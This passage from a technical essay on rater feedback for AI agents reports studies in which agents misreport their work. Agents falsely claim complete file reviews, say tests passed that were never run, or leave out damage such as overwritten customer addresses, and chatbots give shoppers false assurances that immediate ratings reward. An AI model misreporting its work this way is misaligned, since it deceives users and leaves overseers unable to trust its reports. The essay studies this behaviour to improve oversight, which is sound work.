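- "The agent repaired the crash that had stopped customers from paying. It also made four cosmetic fixes."
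- "The agent overwrote some customers' saved addresses and did not restore them. It also made four cosmetic fixes."

If the rater counts only what the summary mentions, the Bradley–Terry formula gives these results:

| What the rater reads about B | B's apparent total | C's total | Chance of preferring B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full log | 7 | 6 | 73% |
| First summary | 9 | 6 | 95% |
| Second summary | 2 | 6 | 2% |

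Checking the two summaries for errors would not reveal the problem, because both are accurate. A rater might suspect that something is missing but couldn't know what.

B's run is short enough to describe completely in three sentences. A summary of a 1,000-step run has to leave things out, so the developer needs a rule about what every summary must include, such as any harm the agent left unrepaired.

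### How far agents' reports depart from the record

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models five file-review tasks, such as a security audit of billing software. They counted a file as read if the agent received even one line that appeared only in that file. By this lenient standard, agents still left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs, although the files were short enough for every model to read in full.

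A separate model then compared each agent's final report with the list of unread files. The table shows the results for three of the models and for all twelve.

| Agent | Incomplete runs | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention it | Falsely claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 3 | 31 | 44 |
| All twelve | 774 | 152 | 213 | 409 |

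Smyth and colleagues call a report misleading if it either hid that the review was incomplete or falsely claimed a complete one. Among incomplete runs, 80.4% of reports were misleading, with rates ranging from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. The two kinds need different remedies because a reader can check a false claim against the log, but has no claim to check when the report doesn't mention that the review was incomplete.

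Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files that some agents left unread. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of these defects, while agents that had opened every file missed 32.4%. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most, 76.8%, but their readers at least knew that the review was incomplete. A rater who sees only the reports may well prefer the false claim to the admission, and training on that preference would reward agents for misreporting their work.

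Requiring agents to delegate parts of the review to helper agents increased the number of files they read, but it did not make their reports reliable. In 50.3% of the reviews that remained incomplete, the agents still claimed the review was complete.

These rates come from deliberately demanding tasks. Smyth and colleagues used large collections of files and spread the evidence across them, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have made that model look worse.

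*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final messages with their logs in thousands of real coding sessions. On average, the message referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median message made four claims about the agent's actions.

Part of that gap comes from the counting method, which matches each claim to at most one action, so "Updated all the payment forms" counts as one action even if the work took twenty. As a second measure, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich gave a model only the final message and asked it to list the types of action in the log, such as reading, editing and running commands. Its lists scored 0.20 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. Reports were almost equally incomplete whether or not the developer later changed the agent's code, so a rater can't treat an incomplete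 report as a sign of bad work.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested whether reports resemble the agent's original plan more than what it did. Their measure is

$$\text{drift} = \frac{\text{LCS}(R,P) - \text{LCS}(R,L)}{|R|}$$

where $R$, $P$ and $L$ are the sequences of action types in the report, the plan and the log, and $|R|$ is the length of the report's sequence. LCS is the length of the longest series of actions that appears in both sequences in the same order, with gaps allowed.

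Suppose an agent plans to read, edit and test, but instead reads, edits and edits again. It then reports that it edited and tested. Both reported actions appear in the plan but only one appears in the log, so the drift is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. Drift is positive when the report is closer to the plan and negative when it is closer to the log.

Across 2,327 sessions, the median drift was zero, so reports did not generally favour the plan. But drift tended to be higher when agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55.

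Some of this correlation follows from the formula. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan, so the report can't match the plan better than it matches the log. Drift can therefore be positive only if the agent departs from the plan. Repeating the calculation with reports swapped between sessions would show how much of the correlation reflects how agents write.

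Some claims had no support in the log. One agent reported that all tests passed when it had searched the test files but never run them. Another reported opening a request to merge its code, but the log contained no such action. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich give no reliable overall rate for such claims because their automatic checker was unreliable. It accepted 66 of the 99 claims they also checked by hand, but they found support in the log for only 36. Developers who use a model to verify self-reports should first check a sample of its verdicts by hand.

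### When another model writes the summary

Research on summaries of other texts suggests what a second model might change when summarising a trajectory. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) found that models' summaries changed the tone of the source in 26.42% of cases and gave extra weight to its beginning in 10.12%.

To measure tone, they had a model label each source and each summary as positive, negative or neutral, and counted the pairs with different labels. To measure position, they divided the source into thirds and calculated how similar the summary was to each third, on a scale where 1 means the same. They counted a summary as favouring the beginning if it scored more than 0.05 higher for similarity to the first third than to the middle third.

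The table combines results from an earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, with results for two models that Alessa and colleagues added at peer reviewers' request.

| Model | Tone changed, product reviews | Tone changed, news interviews | Beginning favoured, product reviews | Beginning favoured, news interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
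| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% | 7.6% | 6.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.5% | 21.9% | 7.0% | 4.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 26.2% | 5.4% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.8% | 45.9% | 19.6% | 13.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 26.5% | 41.9% | 23.7% | 17.6% |

Most of the changes were mild. In the earlier version's detailed results, no model turned a positive text negative or a negative text positive in more than about 4% of cases. The usual change was to or from neutral. Some of these may be labelling errors, since many texts mix praise and criticism but the method gives each text only one label.

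The measure of position is also hard to apply to agents. One peer reviewer objected that the 0.05 threshold was arbitrary and that the measure ignored the end of the text. Another doubted that every part of an interview deserves equal coverage. Equal coverage is clearly wrong for an agent's log, since a summary of B's run should give more space to the lost addresses than to a cosmetic fix, wherever each occurs. The models in the table are also much weaker than those a developer would use now, so the percentages are a poor guide to current summaries of logs.

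Repetition may distort summaries too. Zhai and Ching (2026) argue that AI summaries of Amazon reviews give too much weight to fake reviews, because fake reviews resemble one another and so look like a common theme. An agent's log can contain dozens of similar progress messages and a single line recording serious damage. If a model summarises logs the same way, its summary could emphasise the progress messages and understate or omit the damage, though nobody has shown this for agents.

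One of the more effective remedies Alessa and colleagues tried was to summarise the beginning, middle and end separately, at about equal length, and then join the results. For an agent's run, the developer could divide the log by stage of the task instead. This prevents the summary from skipping a whole stage, but the model could still pick the wrong event within a stage.

### How summaries change readers' opinions

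A distorted summary can sway readers' judgments. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes a test in which 70 people read either original product reviews or model-written summaries of them. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. But the researchers chose examples in which the summary drastically changed the tone, so the gap is not an estimate of an average summary's effect.

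A larger experiment kept the original material and added a summary to it. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 American adults a page of twelve search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Four results described benefits, four described harms and four were neutral. Most participants also saw an AI summary that mentioned only the benefits or only the harms, either at the top of the page or in the middle. Everything in the summary was already in the results.

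Compared with no summary, a summary of the benefits raised ratings of the product or practice by 0.38 points on a six-point scale, and a summary of the harms lowered them by 0.40 points. Each shift is modest, at about a quarter of a standard deviation, but people who saw the benefits summary ended up almost 0.8 points above those who saw the harms summary, though both groups had seen the same evidence. Summaries of harms also changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported, but summaries of benefits had no significant effect on either.

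Where the summary appeared mattered less than whether it appeared at all. Moving it from the middle of the page to the top strengthened its effect on attitudes by 0.15 points for benefits and 0.26 for harms, and only the difference for harms was significant on its own. Moving it had no significant effect on intentions or policy support.

Participants could not open the search results, and most finished the study in under five minutes. A rater who can search the log has a better chance of noticing what a summary omits. But Xu and colleagues found some evidence that summaries of benefits had more influence on people who knew less about the topic, and a rater opening a new log knows nothing about the run. Placing the summary below the log, so that it doesn't set the rater's starting opinion, may help a little, though the small effect of position suggests the summary would still influence the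 rater.

### What people check when the work looks finished

People with access to the evidence may not examine the right part of it. In interviews for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), 17 developers said they relied on spot checks and rules of thumb, even though they mostly gave their agents fairly small tasks.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied how such checks fail. They asked 36 people to complete short programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but still passed the automatic check participants had to run. The researchers had warned everyone that this check covered only basic functions. The table shows how far people got in the 71 cases with a silent defect.

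| Result | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required check | 6 |
| Made general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not one that could reveal the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example or testing a cancelled charge might not have exposed this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have, because the balance should have been zero. People therefore needed to think of the right test, and more time with the code or another general check might not have led them to it.

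Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had succeeded. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Discarding labels from unsure raters would therefore have left most of these errors in place.

Ratings of thoroughness were more informative, but only when Dissanayake and colleagues compared the same person's ratings across tasks. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed another, and they rated their checking 0.93 points higher on average for the task where they caught the defect. Participants also spent longer on tasks where they fixed the defect (10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8 when they didn't), although they presumably spent some of that time on the repair.

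The failure rate would differ for other tasks, since success ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest. Participants were also writing code with an agent rather than rating a finished run. Still, the passing check resembled a favourable summary because it was true but covered only part of the work.

Better displays of the record can help people find information. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) compared a structured view of coding agents' runs with the ordinary log, using ten questions about what had happened and where the errors were. People answered 95% of the questions correctly with the structured view and 76% with the log. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people answered questions about an agent's activity, output and errors. They were more accurate with a new viewer than with an existing one (93% compared with 80%) and finished faster.

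Both studies compared ways of organising a record, so they don't show what happens when a short summary replaces it. People in those studies also knew from the questions what to look for. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* had to work that out for themselves, and many failed to.

Making a record easier to use can also make people too sure of their conclusions. In the three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people missed errors and felt overwhelmed when they reviewed long lists of summarised steps. A redesigned interface with an overview for navigating the details made people more confident, especially when they were wrong. The developer should therefore judge a new display by how often raters find known errors, not by how sure they feel.

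### Linking claims to the evidence

Evidence-linked review combines a short overview with access to the record. Each statement in the overview points to the original lines that support it, so the rater can check an important statement without reading everything. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built a method of this kind to find decisions that a user ought to verify. It works in four steps:

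1. Software divides the record into numbered pieces of evidence, such as a command with its result or a paragraph from one of the agent's messages.
2. It groups pieces that belong together into a request, the actions that followed and the agent's response.
3. It arranges these groups by task, in their original order.
4. A model reads the arranged record, describes decisions that the user should check, and cites the numbers of the supporting pieces.

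The first three steps use fixed rules rather than a language model, so the evidence keeps its original wording until the last step. In B's run, the request might be to tidy the address form, the action would be the command that overwrote the addresses, and the response would be whatever the agent told the user about it. A reader who sees all three together can more easily notice if the response doesn't mention the damage.

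Sun and colleagues tested the method on 100 real coding sessions in which a user objected to something the agent had done. Eight models read each session up to the objection and tried to identify the decision that led to it. The table shows how often four of the models cited at least one piece of evidence that human reviewers had approved as relevant.

| Model | Original record | Arranged record |
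|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48% | 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55% | 61% |
| Kimi K3 | 55% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 34% | 37% |

All eight models improved, but even the best found relevant evidence in only 61% of sessions. For three models that Sun and colleagues examined more closely, the average success rate with the original record fell from 67% in the shortest third of sessions to 42% in the longest third. Arranging the evidence raised the rate for the longest third by about 11 percentage points, but almost half of those sessions still had no correct citation.

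They also added the method to a coding agent and tried it on five research tasks. In one, the agent's check of an internet service had passed using saved responses, without contacting the service. In all five tasks, the agent disclosed the main problem, such as this one, only when it had the review tool. Five selected cases are enough to show that the method can work, but not to estimate how often it does.

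The tests measured how well models find evidence, so the benefit to human raters remains an inference. Links also can't reveal an omission. A rater who follows every link in the first summary of B's run will find every statement correct and never reach the lost addresses. A developer can reduce this risk with fixed rules that add certain events to every extract, such as deletions, overwritten data, failed checks and required files that the agent never opened. Claims about results need a link to the step that verified them. If an agent reports that all tests passed, the link should lead to the test run, and if there wasn't one, the display should show that plainly.

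The self-report is still useful if raters treat it like an agent's stated confidence, judging the work first and the report's honesty separately. An agent that did mediocre work and described it accurately would then get a low score for the work and a high score for honesty.

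## Asking before or after the consequences are known

A rater who reads the whole log and checks every claim still can't see what happens after the log ends. The agent's code may fail on the first busy weekend, or the supplier it recommended may turn out to be unreliable. A rating made when the agent finishes is therefore partly a forecast of what the work will lead to and how much those results will matter to the people affected.

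Psychologists call the second guess affective forecasting, which means predicting how one will feel about a future outcome. People usually know whether an event will feel good or bad, but they are worse at predicting how strong the feeling will be and how long it will last. They often overestimate both, an error called the impact bias.

### Breakups and tenure decisions

*Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998) compared people's predictions of how happy they would be after an event with reports from others who had been through it. In one study, 532 students rated their general happiness from 1 to 7. Those who had never been through a breakup predicted how happy they would be two months after one, and single students predicted how happy they would be six months into a relationship. In another study, 33 assistant professors predicted how happy they would be after getting or being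 refused tenure (a permanent post), and former assistant professors from the same college reported how happy they were.

| Event | Predicted happiness | Reported happiness |
|---|---|---|
| Breakup, up to two months later | 3.89 | 5.42 |
| New relationship, up to six months later | 5.79 | 5.91 |
| Tenure granted, first five years | 5.90 | 5.24 |
| Tenure refused, first five years | 3.42 | 4.71 |

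The assistant professors expected the decision to make a difference of about 2.5 points over the first five years, but the reported difference was about 0.5 points and could be due to chance. Single students, however, were nearly right about relationships, and the professors' predictions for years six to ten were close to what people reported.

These comparisons are between different people, so some of the gap may come from who was in each group. For example, a student who has just been through a breakup may have wanted it. Only seven people in the tenure study had been refused tenure within the past five years, so chance could explain that result much more easily than the breakup result, which is based on 36 recent breakups.

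Gilbert and colleagues list several reasons for such errors. They concentrate on immune neglect, the failure to foresee how well one will explain away a disappointment. That matters less for a rater judging somebody else's software. Another reason they list seems more relevant. People may imagine their first reaction and then correct too little for the passage of time. A rater who is relieved to see the payment page working may similarly start from that relief when guessing how useful agent B's work will be next month.

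### Giving too much weight to one visible difference

People also tend to think about the event and forget everything else that will be happening, an error called focalism. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) give the example of football fans who, when imagining how they will feel after a big win, think about the game but not the deadlines, car repairs and visitors that will also affect their mood.

Schkade and Kahneman (1998), in *Does Living in California Make People Happy?*, tested a version of this with 1,993 students at two universities in the Midwest and two in California. Some rated their own satisfaction with life from −5 to +5. Others rated how satisfied a student who shared their values and interests would be at one of the other universities.

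Students in the two regions were equally satisfied with their lives, with a difference of 0.01 points after adjusting for the make-up of the samples. But Midwestern students predicted that Californians would be 0.57 points more satisfied than Midwesterners, and Californian students predicted a difference of 0.64. Both groups were right that Californians like their weather more, since satisfaction with winter weather differed by about four points, but they wrongly assumed that weather noticeably affects overall life satisfaction.

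The order of questions can create the same problem. Schkade and Kahneman describe a study in which students said how happy they were and how many dates they had been on in the past month. The correlation between the answers was 0.12 when the happiness question came first and 0.66 when the dating question did. If this carries over to agents, asking about the payment page just before asking for an overall verdict on B would give that page extra weight. A developer can ask for the overall verdict first, or ask about every important part of the run.

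A rater can overestimate consequences and still give the right preference label. If the rater expects every benefit and harm to be twice as large as it will be, they estimate A's total as 36 and B's as 14, and still prefer A. The label changes only when the rater exaggerates some consequences more than others. This happened with California, where people focused on one easily observed difference and neglected the rest.

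### A dispute about what the question meant

In most of these studies, people first imagine an event and predict how happy they will be "in general" some time later. Later, they report how happy they are, without any mention of the event. In *Accuracy and Artifact*, Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) suspected that people misunderstand the first question. Because they have just imagined the event, they may think the question is about how they will feel about it.

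Levine and colleagues tested this with 394 students who had a favourite in the 2008 US presidential election. Three weeks before the vote, the students predicted how happy they would be if Barack Obama won. Just after he won, half reported how happy they were in general and half how happy they were about his victory.

The first group showed the usual bias. Obama's supporters were less happy than they had predicted, by about half a standard deviation, and John McCain's supporters were happier than they had predicted, by about 1.4 standard deviations. In the second group, McCain's supporters predicted accurately and Obama's were slightly happier than they had expected. The correlation between prediction and experience was 0.30 in the first group and 0.89 in the second. The 0.89 somewhat overstates how well individuals predicted their own feelings, because it includes both camps, and it takes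 little self-knowledge to predict that the winner's supporters will be happier about the result.

In another experiment, students reported how they had understood the question. Of those who had predicted their happiness "in general", 75% thought the question meant their happiness when the election came to mind. In a study of exam grades, adding two questions to clarify the meaning made predictions less extreme and reduced the overestimate.

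Levine and colleagues also combined 84 earlier studies with 9,870 participants. The table shows how far predictions exceeded experience, in standard deviations.

| Question about the experience | Asked immediately | Asked after a delay |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings in general | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Feelings about the event | −0.01 | 0.37 |

Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that this analysis left out studies that contradicted its claim, misclassified and miscoded others, and merged conditions meant to have opposite effects. In *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013) report that Wilson and Gilbert's recalculation put the overestimate of feelings about the event at 0.53 after a delay and at 0.35 or 0.50 immediately, depending on which studies were included. They disputed the recoding and showed that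 the general question asked after a delay still produced the largest error when they left out the conditions meant to reduce the bias.

One experiment addressed a disagreement about whether a gap of a few minutes counts as a delay. People who read a summary of an article about a child's death predicted how bad they would feel after reading all of it, averaging 4.92 on a nine-point scale. Those who read the article and rated their feelings at once averaged 4.33, which was not significantly lower. People who answered questions about the writing before rating their feelings averaged 3.41, and those who first watched a neutral two-minute video averaged 2.93. Measuring feelings even two minutes late can therefore make an earlier prediction look wrong.

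Both sides accept that people overestimate how much an event will affect their general mood later on. They disagree about whether people also misjudge their feelings about the event itself. Later findings are mixed. *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* (2024) cites studies that found overestimates, underestimates and accurate predictions. In *Using emotion to guide decisions* (2023), people predicted the intensity of their emotions more accurately than their frequency or duration.

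A rater asked "How much better off will the shop be next month?" may answer a different question, "How good is this repair?" A developer who wants to check early ratings against later ones should use the same wording both times. If only the later question mentions the repair, a difference between the answers may come from the wording rather than from anything that happened in between.

### Rating a chatbot after simulated consequences

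Raters also have to guess what the work will lead to, which the research on feelings doesn't cover. An AI system can influence that guess directly by making its work sound better than it is. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied this with chatbots that advise shoppers, diners and students choosing courses. It is the closest experiment to the problem of when to ask for feedback on an agent's work.

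In the shopping task, a customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and a choice of three products. The chatbot can see every product's features, but the customer has to ask. Liang and colleagues scored the result as follows:

- Buying nothing is worth 0.
- Buying a product that doesn't meet the requirement is worth −1.
- Buying a suitable product is worth the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when $400 would have been enough is worth 0.8.

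A customer who rates the chatbot straight after the conversation has to rely on what it said. In simplified form, the two ways of valuing the advice are

$$V_{\text{before}} = \sum_s b(s)\,U(s), \qquad V_{\text{after}} = \sum_s p(s)\,U(s)$$

where $s$ is a possible state of the world, such as "this television has 8K resolution", and $U(s)$ is what the purchase is worth in that state. The customer's belief after the conversation is $b(s)$, and $p(s)$ is the probability used to simulate the outcome. The chatbot's answers can change $b$ but not $p$.

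Suppose buying a $500 television is worth 0.8 to a customer if it is 8K and −1 if it isn't. The chance that it is 8K is only 20%, but a chatbot's assurances make the customer 90% confident. The purchase then seems worth 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.62, but its average value across simulated outcomes is 0.2 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.64. If the chatbot had been honest, the customer would not have bought the television, for a value of 0. Feedback given before the outcome is known therefore rewards the false assurance over the honest answer, while feedback given afterward favors the honest answer.

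Liang and colleagues trained chatbots on both kinds of feedback, using a larger language model in place of real customers. The model chose whether to buy, simulated the outcome and picked the better of two conversations. It gave immediate feedback before seeing any outcome, and hindsight feedback after learning how the simulated purchase had turned out, such as whether the product met the requirement. In the main shopping test, training on immediate feedback raised satisfaction while the real value to customers fell below zero, whereas training on hindsight feedback raised both.

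Next, 200 people each shopped with help from one of the two trained chatbots. They made a decision and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met their requirement, and they could return it. Afterward, everyone rated the chatbot again.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
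| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

A developer who saw only the first row would have had no reason to prefer either chatbot. In the other three rows, the chatbot trained with hindsight did better. "Regret" here means people's second thoughts about a purchase, not the measure of decision quality in the regret preference model.

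Real people made simulated purchases and learned the outcome within the same session. The study therefore shows the value of knowing a hidden fact, but it doesn't test the effect of living with a result for months. The task also suits the method unusually well, because one fact largely determines whether the advice was good. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer processes with many stages may need simulations that adapt to the situation.

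That caution applies to most agent work. A simulation of B's run is useful only if it includes a returning customer whose saved address is gone. It must also not take its facts from the agent's closing message, because a simulator that reads "all customer data is intact" could repeat the claim as a consequence. Liang and colleagues' argument depends on keeping the simulated outcome independent of what the AI told the user. Where possible, a developer could observe the consequences instead of imagining them, for example by placing test orders from existing accounts in a copy of the shop.

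### What waiting costs

Judging a run by its real consequences avoids the simulator's mistakes, but those consequences take time to appear. Agents improve so quickly that a label arriving three months after a run may describe an agent no longer in use. Delayed labels can still improve a reward model, but they come too late to stop that agent from repeating its mistakes.

Outcomes also depend on luck, but people tend to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when the person deciding couldn't have known. This is called outcome bias. In the experiments in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), students read about other people's medical decisions and gambles. They understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had. They still rated the thinking behind a decision as better when the outcome was good, although those who were asked said outcomes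 shouldn't count.

Collecting more labels doesn't necessarily correct for luck. One example is the choice between the untested database conversion from earlier, which is equally likely to be worth 4 or −10, and leaving the database alone, which is worth 0.

| What the rater judges by | Chance of preferring the conversion |
|---|---|
| The average outcome, −3 | 5% |
| The outcome, when it is 4 | 98% |
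| The outcome, when it is −10 | Almost 0% |
| The outcome, across many runs | 49% |

Raters who judge by the outcome prefer the conversion about half the time, so a reward model that isn't given the later outcome would score it almost the same as leaving the database alone. Good and bad luck don't average out correctly because a preference label records which run was better but not by how much, so a loss of 10 counts the same as a gain of 4. Asking raters for the size of the benefit or harm would preserve this information.

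The longer people wait for feedback, the more causes there are to choose from when something goes wrong. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied how people assign blame when two AI systems contribute to a result. They analysed the choices of 26 people who each played six rounds of a naval strategy game. Once a minute for up to seven minutes, one AI advisor recommended how many aircraft to use for defence and another how many to use for attack. The player made the final decision.

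Scores depended mainly on the timing of the defence and less on the timing of the attack. Players did better when they sent defending aircraft late and a few at a time. But players who kept the same defensive strategy often switched from attacking early to attacking late after a bad round, and did so much less often after a good one. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong part of their strategy, and with it the wrong advisor.

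The evidence that delay caused this is weaker. No group received faster feedback for comparison, and players could see a running score during each round. Difficulty changed between rounds, so a bad score didn't always mean a bad strategy. Parakh and Feigh also inferred blame from what players changed next, rather than asking them what went wrong.

Even so, raters of agents will face a similar situation. When parcels get lost a month after B's run, other agents and people will have worked on the shop too, and the owner may blame whichever change comes to mind first. A delayed rating should therefore come with evidence that links the outcome to a step, such as the time each missing address changed.

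### Rating once or twice

The choice of timing depends on what the label should measure:

| When raters judge | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| At the end of the run | Quality of decisions, and results that a test can show at once | Favours work that only looks good |
| After the consequences | Benefits and harms that appear in use | Slow, and affected by luck and other causes |
| Both times | Telling bad decisions from bad luck | Needs two sessions, and the first rating may influence the second |

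An immediate rating is enough for a program that either sorts a list correctly or doesn't. For advice, security work or code that others must maintain, it can miss most of what matters, as the shoppers' first ratings did.

In a two-stage protocol, the rater first judges whether the agent's decisions made sense given what it knew, and the developer stores that answer. The rater then learns what happened and judges the result separately. If the conversion worked, the rater can still score the decision low and the outcome high, and the developer can train on whichever score fits the chosen standard.

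The first rating has to be recorded at the time, because people's memory of an earlier judgment is unreliable. *Affective forecasting* (Coleman, 2022) describes a study of kidney transplant patients who expected their quality of life to rise by about 25 points out of 100 and later reported a rise of 15. After the operation, they also remembered their earlier quality of life as much lower than they had rated it at the time. A rater who has seen the missing parcels may similarly remember doubting B all along.

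Following up every run would be expensive, so a developer could collect immediate ratings for all runs and delayed ratings for a random sample. If the two usually agree for some type of task, immediate ratings are probably good enough for that type. Some of the delayed ratings should come from people who never gave an immediate one, to check whether committing to an early score makes raters reluctant to change it. The developer should also set the follow-up interval in advance and use the same one for both runs in a pair, since results that have been in use for a month have had more time to cause visible problems than results in use for a week.

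## Testing a feedback protocol for presentation effects

A developer can't predict from the studies described so far how much a particular display will change the choices of a particular group of raters, but can measure this by running an experiment with those raters.

People can be wrong about whether a display influenced them, as they were with vivid messages, so asking raters would be quicker but could mislead. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an older experiment in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody gave its position as a reason. In Wu's own study, 50 people chose between two AI responses and then explained their choice on a page that showed the chosen response again. In a fifth of the trials, the page showed the rejected response instead, and people missed 91% of these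 swaps.

### A controlled comparison

The experiment has five steps:

1. Choose a set of trajectory pairs and keep it fixed. Include some pairs with a known answer, such as a run and the same run with a harmful step added.
2. Prepare two faithful presentations of every pair, such as a log and a graph with the same information.
3. Randomly assign raters to two groups. One group will see each pair twice in the same presentation, and the other will see it once in each.
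4. Have everyone judge the pairs, wait, and judge them again. Within each group, half the raters should start with the log and half with the graph.
5. Compare how often the two groups change their choices.

To check that the presentations are faithful, the developer can ask a few other people factual questions about them, such as whether agent B lost any customers' addresses. The presentations should also use the same wording, because raters can reasonably infer something about the work from how it is described.

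The protocol needs the group that sees the same presentation twice because people change their minds even when the presentation stays the same. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of AI responses again after three days. They preferred the same response in only 68.0% of 75 comparisons, and in 58.6% of those where their first preference had been slight. A developer who changed the display between sessions without a comparison group might have blamed the display for all of this inconsistency.

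A repeat should also keep the two runs in the same order. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reversed the order of the responses when it repeated a pair. This is a good overall check of stability, but a changed answer could come from either the new order or ordinary inconsistency. The same project included pairs of identical responses to test whether people were paying attention. In a preference task, identical runs would also reveal a position effect, since raters have no other reason to favour one side.

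Raters may also recognise a repeated pair more easily when it looks the same as before, and give the same answer from memory. This would exaggerate the effect of changing the display. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) recommends putting at least 20 other items between repeats and using separate sessions where possible.

### How many comparisons the test needs

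Suppose raters change 15% of their choices when the presentation stays the same and 27% when it changes. The excess is 12 percentage points. The number of comparisons needed in each group is approximately

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[d_1(1-d_1) + d_2(1-d_2)\right]}{(d_2 - d_1)^2}$$

where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the two disagreement rates. The constants give the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size at the 5% significance level. With rates of 0.15 and 0.27, the result is 177, and a slightly more exact formula gives 180.

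| Same presentation | Changed presentation | Comparisons per group |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 27% | 180 |
| 15% | 21% | 640 |
| 32% | 44% | 260 |

The last row uses the rater inconsistency reported in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. Noisier raters make the same 12-point excess harder to detect, and halving the excess more than triples the number of comparisons needed.

Each comparison consists of two judgments of the same pair, so the first row requires 720 judgments across both groups. If a rater needs 20 minutes per trajectory, as the annotators in *Counsel* did, the judgments would take 480 hours. A developer could use shorter trajectories, but the result might not hold for long ones.

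The formula is also valid only if the comparisons are independent. Comparisons from the same rater are not, because someone who skips to the end of one log will probably do the same with the next. If each rater makes $m$ comparisons whose results have a correlation of $\rho$, the developer must multiply the required number by $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With ten comparisons per rater and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so each group needs about 340 comparisons from 34 raters. The test also needs many different pairs, because a developer who collects many judgments of the same pair learns more about that pair than about the display in general.

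*Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* (Li, Papay and Klinger, 2025) shows why both the baseline and the independence assumption matter. The researchers gave people different versions of the instructions for rating how offensive a text was or naming the emotion in it. Each person saw only one version per task. The researchers then measured how far the answers to each version differed from the answers to the original, with 0 meaning no difference.

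For offensiveness, reversing the order of the answer options produced a difference of 0.32. But trivially changing a conjunction produced one of 0.31, so most of the first difference was probably ordinary variation among small groups. Li and colleagues found some statistically significant effects, mainly from changing the answer options. Asking for a confidence score also changed the offensiveness ratings, and telling people to be careful changed the emotion labels. A developer who adds such a request to only one presentation will be testing two changes at once. The study's significance tests treated answers as independent although each person rated about 20 texts, so the weaker effects are less certain than they appear.

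### Why the direction matters more than the rate

A disagreement rate measures how often choices change between displays, but not in which direction. Suppose raters compare agents A and B 200 times, using both the log and the graph each time, and their choices differ in 54 comparisons (27%). If B is preferred only in the graph in 27 of these and only in the log in the other 27, it receives the same number of votes with both displays. If the split is 39 to 15, the disagreement rate is still 27%, but B receives 24 more votes with the graph than with the log, which could raise its share from 50% to 62%.

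The rate can also miss a consistent shift. Let $p$ be the chance that a rater prefers A in the log, and $q$ the chance in the graph. If the rater's two answers are otherwise independent, the expected disagreement rates are

$$d_{\text{same}} = p(1-p) + q(1-q), \qquad d_{\text{changed}} = p(1-q) + q(1-p)$$

where $d_{\text{same}}$ is the average for the two presentations. Subtracting one from the other gives

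$$d_{\text{changed}} - d_{\text{same}} = (p-q)^2$$

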